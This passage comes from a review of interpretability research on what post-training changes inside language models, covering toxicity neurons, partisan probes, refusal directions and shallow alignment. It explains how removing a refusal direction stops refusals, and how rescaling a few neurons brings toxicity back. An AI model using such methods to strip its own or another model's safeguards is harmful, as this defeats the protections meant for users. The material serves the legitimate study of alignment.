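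*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient version for AI agents that work through many steps. The frozen model makes several attempts in parallel, a second network predicts how much reward each attempt will earn, and the system repeatedly drops weak attempts and copies strong ones. As the number of attempts grows, the results approach the solution above. The method beat prompting in tests on online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game. With enough computing power at run time, it also beat a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the weights.

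These systems show that the objective permits a change in outputs alone. The filter or the second network still has to distinguish a sneer from a civil reply. When a developer trains a single model instead, the model has to make that distinction internally.

Trained networks can also produce the same outputs with different internal representations. A network that doubles a number and then triples it gives the same result as one that triples first and then doubles, but the intermediate number differs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyses such differences in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. In these networks, the internal representation affects what a linear probe can read and how well the network withstands noise.

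Two language models that give identical outputs on every input can still represent concepts differently in their earlier layers, but their final layers have less freedom to differ. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that the final-layer activations of two such models differ only by an invertible affine map, which amounts to a change of coordinates. The proof assumes that neither final layer has spare dimensions that the output ignores. Under that assumption, a linear probe for insults that works on one model's final layer has an exact counterpart on the other's.

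Real models' output distributions never match exactly, and a near match guarantees much less about their representations than an exact one. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, construct pairs of models whose KL divergence shrinks towards zero while no linear map relates their final representations. They also found that image classifiers with similarly good performance could have substantially different internal representations. A small KL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that training left a model's concepts unchanged. However, the constructed pairs are extreme cases, and a fine-tuned model starts from its reference model's weights, which makes such a difference unlikely.

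### Training still has to change the network

The solution describes where training should end up, and gradient descent gets there by adjusting weights in small steps. To make a civil reply more likely after a hostile message, without making the model treat every message as hostile, the weights must produce different activations for hostile and other messages or make better use of a difference that already exists. The objective permits a surface change but doesn't imply one, because word avoidance, a disconnection and a moved boundary could all earn about the same reward on the training prompts and, like plus and quus, give different outputs on others.

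Ordinary training changes some layers of the network more than others. Zhao and colleagues found that base and fine-tuned models were least alike in their last layers, where the weights had also changed most.

The middle layers were the best ones to train, although other layers changed most. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on school mathematics problems when a light form of fine-tuning changed only its middle layers, compared with 28% when the training changed all layers. In supervised fine-tuning, the same data and kind of loss can therefore produce different internal changes, depending on which weights the developer allows to change.

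### Which tokens of an answer change

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) measured how highly a base model ranked each token of a post-trained model's answers, given the prompt and the answer up to that point. Across 1,000 examples with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the base model ranked the chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of models, 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Here", and words used in apologies and refusals. The base and post-trained models differed less later in an answer.

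The method favours the conclusion many people drew from this, that post-training is superficial. The base model is given the post-trained model's opening words before it predicts the next one, so it only has to continue in a direction those words have already set. A single early word can determine whether a reply is an apology or an insult. The word "cannot" was also treated as a matter of style, although it may determine whether the model does what the user asked.

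Two theoretical papers from 2026 try to explain why the changes cluster at the start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) proves a theorem that covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The theorem builds on the fact that training has little effect on a token the model already predicts with high probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's raw score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.8 at $p = 0.2$ but only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Refusals are formulaic, so once one has begun, the base model can often predict how it continues.

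The theorem assumes that after some position in each training answer, the base model gives each remaining token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, for a small $\epsilon$. The size of the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is then below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is an assumed limit on how sharply the raw scores respond to the weights. Lyu and colleagues extend this to many training steps by keeping the steps small and assuming limits on the second derivatives and the loss gradient. They conclude that the probabilities at those positions stay close to the base model's.

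The assumptions of near-certainty and small steps both limit how far the theorem applies to real training. The allowed step size shrinks as the number of steps grows, so the result covers only training that moves the weights a limited distance. Lyu and colleagues checked two Llama models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5. They describe this as support for a soft version of the near-certainty assumption. But with $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $C$, which gives no reason to expect smaller gradients at later positions. The argument still makes early concentration plausible, but it doesn't prove it for these models.

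Young's *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (2026) analyses the KL-penalised objective with a harm score in place of the reward. A token receives a training signal only if the choice of token changes the expected harm of the finished answer. Suppose half of a model's replies are insulting, and the first word moves the chance of an insult to either 10% or 90%. That word then accounts for 64% of the variance in the harm score. If another 99 words share the rest equally, Young's upper limit on the gradient is about 13 times lower for each of them than for the first. The gradient is exactly zero for any tokens that come after the score is already determined.

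The solution to the objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then normalizes. If an answer's opening determines its reward, this factor is the same for every continuation of that opening, so it cancels out of their probabilities given the opening. The ideal trained model therefore changes how often it uses each opening but continues each one as the reference model would.

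Young overstates the case in concluding that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, meaning changes that extend throughout an answer. A polite reply can turn nasty in its last line, so its score may not be settled until then. Young's account of where training ends up also treats each position as if it had its own parameters, but a language model uses the same weights at every position. A weight change prompted by the first word can therefore affect later words.

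Some of the concentration may come from the data. Qi, Qiu and colleagues, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, truncated preference data at various points before training on it, and found that what distinguishes preferred answers is often in their early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the concentration to how language models learn from sequences, arguing that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction. That can't be the whole explanation, because pre-training has the same sequential structure and still teaches models to predict late tokens well.

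Later measurements show that training can reach the rest of an answer. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Under SimpleRL, a cautious training method, more than 98% of positions in answers to competition mathematics problems hardly changed. Under DAPO, which allows more exploration and has no KL penalty, more than 83% hardly changed. The changes were largest at the start of an answer and rose slightly at the end, with sporadic changes throughout. Supervised fine-tuning changed responses more broadly, especially where the base model had been unsure of the next token, which fits the reasoning behind the June theorem.

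Meng and colleagues then tested whether these few changes mattered. They had the base model write solutions but used the SimpleRL model's next token where the two disagreed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer raised accuracy from 8% to more than 25%, matching the trained model. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered its accuracy to about 8%. Reproducing DAPO's larger gains took about 280 replacements. A small number of changed tokens is therefore poor evidence that training had little effect.

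Where the two models' predictions differed strongly, the DAPO model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, and only about 5% of its most likely tokens had a base probability below 0.01. Training therefore seems to have selected among existing options more than it created new ones. But a model could select better because it sorts cases better or because it acts more reliably on a category it already had, and token probabilities don't show which.

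Developers can also change the objective to train later positions directly. Young proposes a penalty at every position for failing to turn back from a bad answer, measured by the probability of words such as "Sorry". Where the original score is already settled, the solution again multiplies the base model's probabilities by an exponential factor. If the base model had a 1% chance of turning back at some position, a penalty of strength 5 there would raise it to about 60%. The penalty would change the model's outputs further into the answer, but it might not change the model's concepts, because it depends on the probability of particular words. A model could reduce the penalty by writing "Sorry" and then finishing the insult.

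## Toxicity and partisanship: internal comparisons that find the old structure still present

The training objective allows a model's outputs to change while its concepts stay the same, but that doesn't mean this happens in practice. Two case studies compared a model's internals before and after post-training, and both concluded that the old structure was still there. One studied toxic language in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and the other studied partisan politics in Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024. The evidence about toxicity is much stronger.

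### How GPT-2 came to swear less

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, worked with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. Each layer contains 4,096 neurons that read the model's activations and add to them. If the activations at some token form the vector $x$, the neurons together add

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4096} \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Every neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, both made of weights. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the activations $x$ point in the same direction as the key, and the function $\sigma$ converts this product into how strongly the neuron fires. The neuron then adds its value vector, scaled by that strength, which makes some next words more likely and others less likely.

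To find the neurons behind toxic text, the researchers trained a probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction and checked which words these promoted. Many promoted swear words, and one promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

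These vectors influence what the model writes. The researchers gave GPT-2 a set of 1,199 openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) that tend to provoke extremely toxic text, and an automated service scored the continuations for toxicity. Subtracting one toxic value vector from the last layer's activations cut the average score from 0.453 to 0.305.

The researchers then prepared 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences for DPO. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own. GPT-2 wrote the rejected one while a steering method pushed its activations towards the probe's toxic direction. After about 6,000 pairs, training stopped improving the model, and toxicity had fallen to 0.208 with little loss of general language ability. GPT-2 now continued "You are such a piece of" with "work", although a swear word was still the third most likely continuation.

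The weights had barely changed. Every parameter, including the toxic neurons' keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value (1 means two vectors point in the same direction). But the toxic neurons now fired much less.

Lee and colleagues traced the drop to neurons in earlier layers that are nominally inactive. In GPT-2, the activation function $\sigma$ turns a negative input into a small negative number instead of zero, so an inactive neuron still adds a tiny negative multiple of its value vector. DPO shifted many of these value vectors slightly towards the region of activation space where the toxic neurons fire. The negative multiplier reverses each shift, so each of these neurons pushes the activations slightly away from that region.

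As an example with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 inactive neurons each output −0.1, and training moves each one's value vector 0.002 units towards the toxic region. Each neuron's contribution then changes by −0.1 × 0.002 = −0.0002 units, so together they push the activations 2 units away from the region. Activations that were 1.5 units inside it now fall outside, though no single neuron has changed noticeably.

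To confirm this account, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons in the trained model by ten, which made those neurons respond more strongly. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its starting level, without any retraining.

This is good evidence of disconnection. The toxic neurons still promote the same words, and training mostly keeps the model out of the states that activate them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes were so small and widely spread because the KL penalty discourages large shifts in the weights. It can only do this indirectly, since it applies to output probabilities.

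The experiment is weaker evidence about whether feedback can correct a concept. No rater compared the pairs, and the rejected answers were toxic as measured by a direction already present in GPT-2's activations, so training on them could hardly teach the model that its boundary for toxicity was in the wrong place. A better test would use raters who disagree with the base model about certain cases, such as whether condescension is toxic.

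The result also doesn't rule out word avoidance. Most of the vectors that Lee and colleagues examined promote rude vocabulary, and a model that had learned only to avoid that vocabulary would also replace a swear word with "work". Testing whether the model also avoids contempt expressed in clean language would separate word avoidance from avoidance of toxicity itself.

### Small shifts across every neuron

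*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study co-written by Lee, found the first explanation incomplete. The researchers trained four models on the same kind of pairs. They then took each original model and changed only the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity, setting each to its average strength after DPO. If damping these neurons were the main cause, toxicity should have fallen nearly as far as it did under DPO. It fell by only 24% of that amount in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

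The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. After DPO, a little over half of them contributed less to the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. These opposing changes mostly cancelled, leaving a net reduction.

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that helped into four groups, by whether the neuron's value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Neurons pointing towards toxicity became less active, and those pointing away from it became more active. In Llama, each group held about a quarter of the helpful neurons. The first study had considered only the positively active neurons that pointed towards toxicity.

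| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original model with 256 toxic neurons reset | Original model with all four groups reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Resetting all four groups lowered toxicity about as much as DPO, and in two models more, probably because it left out the neurons that DPO had pushed the wrong way. (The GPT-2 scores differ from the earlier ones because this study used another automated scorer.)

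The researchers also imitated DPO without any training. They changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. Llama's toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, although its text also overlapped less with the real continuations of Wikipedia sentences. So the original Llama already had what it needed to write less toxic text, including a usable distinction between toxic and harmless, though DPO may still have changed that distinction.

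A single probe direction could also miss a change within the category. When Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 into three directions, many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. Training could change how a model distinguishes hate speech from ordinary swearing without changing its overall toxicity direction.

The follow-up found the effect spread thinly over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a developer trying to repair the model has no obvious part to delete, as there would be if seven neurons were responsible. Yang and colleagues suspect that a small disturbance almost anywhere could bring some toxicity back.

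### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

The political study makes a bolder claim on less evidence. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Instruct, Meta's post-trained version, and concluded that post-training had left the model's partisan structure intact but disconnected it from what the model writes.

The probe came from a companion paper, Tam's *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026). Tam fed the Instruct model 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained a probe at each layer to predict the author's party. At layer 18, the probe gave a randomly chosen Republican tweet a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam prompted the model to name the author's party, it answered correctly 64.4% of the time. Many of the tweets had no political content, such as one wishing readers a happy Festivus.

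The probe defines a direction $\omega$, and any activation vector $h$ at that layer gets the score $h \cdot \omega$. Positive scores mean Republican and negative scores mean Democratic. Tweets by Democrats averaged −0.086 and tweets by Republicans averaged 0.080.

Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences about contested policies, history, science, and a few matters like cooking a steak. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.235 for the base model and 0.07 for the Instruct model. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the foundation's own voice, while the Instruct model described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. On abortion, the base model argued for access as a right, and the Instruct model summarised the arguments on each side.

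The Heritage Foundation sentence adds a good deal to the base model's standard deviation. It scored 1.253 in that model, nearly five standard deviations above the average. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 0.20, still almost three times the Instruct model's.

Tam used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at once. Tam read the tweets that most activated the highest-ranked features and found five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration or advocacy of progressive legislation. These five fired occasionally in the base model but stayed at zero on all 84 prompts in the Instruct model.

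### Present, but perhaps not intact

The probe's success on the Instruct model shows that information about partisanship is present after post-training. Showing that the structure is "intact", meaning the same as before, also requires measuring the base model.

Tam didn't train a probe on the base model. Post-training may have rotated or rebuilt the partisan direction, in which case $\omega$ would correspond to something else in the base model, and a score of 1.253 there need not mean "very Republican". Tam acknowledges in a footnote that the base model's scores should not be read as partisan. So the fall from 0.235 to 0.07 shows only that the prompts vary less along $\omega$ in the Instruct model, not that post-training compressed a partisan signal.

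The Instruct model's scores are hard to interpret too. They averaged 0.169, about twice the average for Republicans' tweets, yet the model wrote balanced text. Tam attributes about two thirds of the 0.169 to a constant in the autoencoder that reflects the average congressional tweet. That can't be quite right, because the constant is 0.114 and the average tweet must score between the two party averages, −0.086 and 0.080. Tam more convincingly attributes another part to a feature that fires on numbered lists and formal citations, which was the largest contributor on 83 of the 84 prompts. Republicans happened to use that format more in the tweets, so the probe partly measures style.

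Prompt formatting could also affect the scores. A chat model normally receives a user's message inside special markers, so every prompt ends with the same few tokens. Tam doesn't specify whether the Instruct model's prompts had these markers, or which token the activations came from. If they came from a shared final marker, the scores would probably cluster regardless of what post-training had done to the model's politics. Running the base model on prompts with the same markers would check this.

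The silent features are evidence of an internal change, which is hard to reconcile with the word "intact". On average, only 18 of the 64 features active on a prompt were the same in both versions. Across all the prompts, the Instruct model used 244 distinct features and the base model used 706. Part of the difference may come from the autoencoder, which Tam trained on the Instruct model's activations and applied to the base model's. But *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that an autoencoder trained on a base Gemma model worked almost as well on the chat version, so a poor fit is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

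These features also rarely fired in the base model, so their inactivity after post-training is less striking than it sounds. In the base model, the anti-Biden feature fired only on the prompt about the Heritage Foundation. A feature for social justice advocacy fired on six prompts, three of which were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The post-trained model may have lost a political response or just a few stray activations.

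### The steering test on 12 prompts

Tam's main evidence that training cut the path to the output comes from steering. Tam took two policy features, three style features and the full probe direction, and added each to the layer-18 activations at five strengths, including zero. With 12 prompts, this gave 360 texts from each version of the model.

Steering changed the scores by the same amount in both versions. Tam takes this to mean that the representations still move in the Instruct model but no longer affect its writing. For a steering direction $d$ and strength $\alpha$, however, the change in score is

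$$(h + \alpha d) \cdot \omega - h \cdot \omega = \alpha\,(d \cdot \omega)$$

The activations $h$ cancel out. Since Tam used the same $d$ and $\omega$ for both versions, the shifts had to be equal, and they would have been equal even in a network trained on no political text. Tam notes that the shift depends only on the product of $d$ and $\omega$, but still counts the equal shifts as a finding about the representations.

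The texts are evidence too. Tam gave both versions an unfinished sentence about diversity programmes in the federal government and pushed them along the anti-Biden feature. The base model called the programmes "a joke", and the Instruct model described what they were designed to do. The examples for the progressive feature are weaker. On abortion, the base model's text began "a right, not a privilege" with or without the push. Tam gives examples of the pattern but doesn't count how many of the 360 texts changed political stance.

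The earlier paper also shows that the probe direction can still affect what the Instruct model writes. When Tam pushed the model along the whole direction on 150 prompts, it wrote partisan text. It completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system when pushed left, and when pushed right it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed to a Republican congressman a quotation that Tam could not trace. With the direction removed, the model still gave a conservative answer to that prompt and left-leaning answers to some others, so this direction isn't its only source of partisan text.

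The two results can both be true. Perhaps single features lost their influence while the full direction kept some, or perhaps the single-feature pushes were too weak because post-training had made the model harder to move. The two papers measured strength in different units, so their results don't show which explanation is right. On this evidence, the old structure's influence is better described as weakened than severed.

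It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond Llama 3.1 8B. Meta post-trained that model with repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, without reinforcement learning, so comparing only the first and last versions can't separate the effects of demonstrations from those of preferences. Other training methods may well act differently inside a model, as *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) found when it compared six.

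Comparing models across training stages would help, and *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) does this for a different property, valence (roughly, good versus bad). In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the valence direction barely moved after pre-training, but its influence on the model's choices grew markedly during DPO, so preference training seems to have strengthened the direction's link to the output. We therefore can't tell from a direction staying in place whether training has weakened such a link.

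### Asking a model to pick a side

The balanced texts in Tam's study seem to contradict the many studies that find language models lean left. Tam argues that most of those studies made the model choose a side. The Political Compass Test, for example, allows four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A model completing an unfinished sentence can present both sides, as the Instruct model did.

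There is good evidence that the format matters. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave the test to ten models without requiring them to choose an answer. Four never chose one. In a sample of responses that didn't choose an answer, 95% stressed that the model couldn't hold opinions and 63% argued both sides.

The researchers then had two models write short pieces, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance. For about a third of the propositions, the models mostly agreed with the proposition in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with it in the written pieces. No proposition showed the reverse pattern, which suggests that some of the multiple-choice result was just a tendency to agree. Small changes in the wording of the question moved each model further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

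More recent work has found similar problems. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models under 300 combinations of language, wording and format. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions depended heavily on the instructions, the language and the answer format. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that 66 models agreed more with left-wing than right-wing Swiss politicians on a policy questionnaire. The same lean did not appear when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Two of the nine voted no on more than 80% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative.

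Still, post-training changes the answers even when the format stays the same, so the format can't explain everything. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), base models from three families scored near zero for political bias, and their instruction-tuned versions scored clearly further left. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that three base models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, mixed liberal and conservative answers at least as much as the median American voter, while their post-trained versions were as consistent as strong partisans.

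When the option to hedge is taken away, post-trained models give more consistent answers than base models do. If post-training had only taught them to hedge, they should instead return to the base model's mixture of views. Training seems to have added default positions as well as a balanced style, which is a problem for the idea that it only masks the base model's views. Base models answer questionnaires badly, though, so some of their apparent mixture may be noise.

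Open-ended tests have their own difficulties. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) asked six models for help with writing about 107 Swedish political issues. GPT's responses were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues, while most of Grok's argued only for the proposition on 50, which could be a left-wing or right-wing position. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) points out that when a user asks for a one-sided text, the result mainly measures obedience. The models leaned less when asked for information or an opinion, but still adjusted towards the user's stance.

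Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) found in *Clash of Languages* that the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in models' neutral point as the choice of model did. They also compared paired requests, one for each side of an issue, and judged that models treated 14.5% of the pairs unevenly. Tam's 84 English prompts can't show whether Llama is even-handed in this sense, because a text can mention both sides and still treat one better.

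### What removal would have looked like

Tam's own probe works on the Instruct model, so post-training did not remove partisanship from Llama. If it had, new probes trained on the Instruct model would fail to tell the parties apart at any layer, and the model would do no better than chance at naming a tweet's party. No direction learned from the base model would make it write like a partisan, and teaching it to do so again would take about as much training as teaching a similar model that had never read any politics. Removal was never very likely, because training a model to answer evenly does not reward it for forgetting who the parties are.

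Even controlling a model's training data may not remove a concept. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on filtered web text and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. Probes for toxicity were only about one percentage point more accurate on average when a quarter of the data came from 4chan than when none did. By this measure, the model trained without 4chan text represented toxicity nearly as well.

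Including toxic text in a model's earlier training data also made post-training better at reducing toxicity. Before post-training, a model with 10% of its data from 4chan wrote more toxic text than a model with none, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. After DPO it wrote less, scoring 27.5 against 38.9. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training works better when the model has a clearer internal concept of toxicity. The models had a billion parameters, and the best proportion of toxic data may differ in larger ones, but the result is evidence against treating a concept's survival as a fault.

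Knowing about partisanship isn't a defect either, since a model needs that knowledge to summarise both sides fairly. Tam's more practical worry is that signs of the user's politics could build up in the activations over a long conversation and lead the model to give partisan answers. That would be a defect, since two people could ask the same question and each get an answer that favours their own side. A developer could train against it by rewarding answers that stay the same whatever the user's politics. If that worked, the partisan probe would probably be as accurate as before.

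## Internal comparisons that find representations moved or reused

The toxicity and partisanship studies each followed a single category through post-training. Researchers who compare several categories or training methods get more varied results. In the same model, post-training can leave one representation almost unchanged and largely replace another. It can also put an existing representation to a new use, which differs from correcting a category, disconnecting it or changing only the wording.

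### Truth stays in place and refusal moves

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families with versions given only supervised fine-tuning and with Instruct versions that had been through every stage of post-training. They examined factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence separately.

To study knowledge, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. For example, they ran the model on the true statement "The city of Paris is in France" and the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France". They then reran the false statement, replacing the activations at one token and one layer with those from the true statement. If the model shifted towards answering "TRUE", the activations at that token and layer carried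 the relevant fact. Repeating this for every token and layer produced a map of where the model stores such facts.

The maps for base Llama and its Instruct version were nearly identical, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements. The researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which inflates the correlations a little. But the same tokens mattered in both models, mainly the city, the country and the last token.

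Activations patched from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the post-trained model can still use the old representations of these facts but has also developed new ones. So post-training leaves the facts in the same place but partly changes how the model encodes them.

For truthfulness, the researchers took a direction from the difference between the model's representations of true and false statements. Probes trained on the base model worked about as well on the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own probes, scoring 95.9% against 94.7% on cities and 80.9% against 82.5% on general facts. The base model's direction also steered the Instruct model about as well as the Instruct model's own direction. On a scale where 1 means a complete switch to the opposite answer, the base model's direction scored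 0.66 to 0.90, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the Instruct model's own. In all of these tests, the model's task was to label statements as true or false, so the results provide little evidence about whether it tells the truth in its own answers.

Refusal was different, because the base model's refusal direction had very little in common with those of the models trained from it. The researchers computed each direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then removed a direction while a model answered 100 harmful requests, and added it while the model answered 100 harmless ones. The table gives the share of Llama's answers that opened with a refusal.

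| Model and test | No change | Model's own direction | Supervised model's direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, removed on harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |
| Instruct, added on harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Supervised only, removed on harmful requests | 99% | 79% | (same as own) | 99% |
| Supervised only, added on harmless requests | 1% | 100% | (same as own) | 85% |

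Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. The last cell of the table doesn't fit this conclusion well, since adding the base model's direction made the supervised model refuse 85% of harmless requests. The supervised model comes from the Tülu project and the Instruct model from Meta, so they aren't two stages of one pipeline, and comparing them doesn't show that a later training stage removed this influence.

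A new refusal direction also doesn't imply a new category of harmful requests. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so the subtraction may mostly pick up what the requests are about. In the Instruct model, which refused nearly all of them, it may mostly pick up the refusal itself. If so, post-training linked the category to refusal and may not have changed the category.

Post-trained models tend to be overconfident compared with base models, and Du and colleagues tested whether "entropy neurons" were responsible. These neurons raise or lower a model's confidence in its next token without changing which token it ranks first. The researchers identified ten in the last layer of each model. The base and post-trained models mostly shared these neurons, which had similar properties in both, so the difference in confidence must come from something else.

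### Supervised fine-tuning changes more than reinforcement learning

Training can also shift categories that don't appear in the training data. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) further trained four post-trained models on mathematics or programming, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with checkable answers. They then measured 15 kinds of behaviour and looked inside the models for seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking, and coordination with other AI systems.

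For each concept, the researchers averaged the activations over examples that showed the behaviour and over examples that didn't, giving $\mu_{\text{pos}}$ and $\mu_{\text{neg}}$. They compared the distance between these averages before and after training:

$$\text{separation ratio} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{after}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{before}}}$$

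Supervised fine-tuning changed the behavioural scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reinforcement learning changed them by 1.53. Supervised fine-tuning also brought the internal averages closer together for some concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, but changed stereotypes and coordination much less. Reinforcement learning largely preserved the distances between them. Across models and checkpoints, the internal and behavioural changes were correlated for all seven concepts, from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking.

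A ratio below 1 doesn't show that a model has become worse at telling the cases apart. Suppose two groups of activations are 10 units apart and each has a spread of 2. If training leaves them 8 units apart with a spread of 1.6, the ratio is 0.8 but the groups overlap as much as before. The ratio would also miss a concept that rotated without shrinking. For sycophancy and power-seeking, the correlation was negative, which Elcock and colleagues attribute to how they signed the direction or the behavioural score. They may be right, but the correlations are only evidence that the two kinds of change occur together and don't establish how one produces the other.

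They found that some behaviours, including sycophancy in one example, got worse early in supervised fine-tuning and then partly recovered, while the activations kept moving away from their starting point. A model can therefore move back towards its old behaviour without moving back towards its old internal state, so a behavioural test that shows no change is weak evidence that the model's internals are unchanged.

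The reinforcement learning here rewarded correct mathematics and working code, so it can't show what preference feedback does to a concept. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this because it compares all four stages of the Tülu 3 pipeline at 8 billion parameters: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

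One study grouped 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia sentences by the similarity of their activations at each layer and treated each group, rather than a direction, as a concept. For every pair of tokens, it compared how closely each of two models grouped that pair. A score of 1 means the two models group the tokens identically. This method works even if the models use different coordinates, so it doesn't require deciding whether a direction in one model corresponds to a direction in the other.

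The largest change came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. The DPO model and the final model were the most alike, with similarity scores of about 0.85 to 0.86 at most layers, and every pair of stages scored above 0.8. Specht and colleagues infer that most concepts form in pre-training and that later stages modify them only moderately.

These scores make the groupings seem more similar than they are, because even unrelated groupings agree about many pairs. If two models each sorted tokens into ten equal groups at random, they would agree about 82% of pairs, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the concepts survived. The real method has a different chance level, because it allows partial membership and leaves many tokens ungrouped. Models from different families are a better baseline, and they scored lower than the Tülu stages did. Like Zhao and colleagues' index, the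 overall score could miss a change in one category, especially one as rare on Wikipedia as insults.

### Preference methods differ from one another

Different methods of training on preferences change a model's internals in different ways. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* applied six of these methods to three already post-trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to tell preferred answers from rejected ones.

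The probes became more accurate after KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and after GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. Their accuracy stayed about the same after PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, and after SimPO, a relative of DPO. In the Llama and Qwen models, preferences became harder to read after DPO and after ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning. The two methods seem to have caused this in different ways. Most of the features shared by the original and trained models survived all six methods, but DPO rotated many of them, while ORPO weakened them.

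The paper's behavioural scores don't support its description of this as DPO degrading the models' understanding of preferences. On a chat benchmark graded by another model, DPO raised Llama's average slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45, and Qwen's from 7.35 to 7.39. A distinction can therefore become harder to detect with a probe while the model's answers remain as good as before. But ORPO cut Llama's score to 2.12, so the internal changes in that case may simply reflect a broken model.

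Another approach is to transplant activations and see which layers carry the preference. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, did this with one small pair, Llama 3.2 1B and its Instruct version, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the measure was

$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

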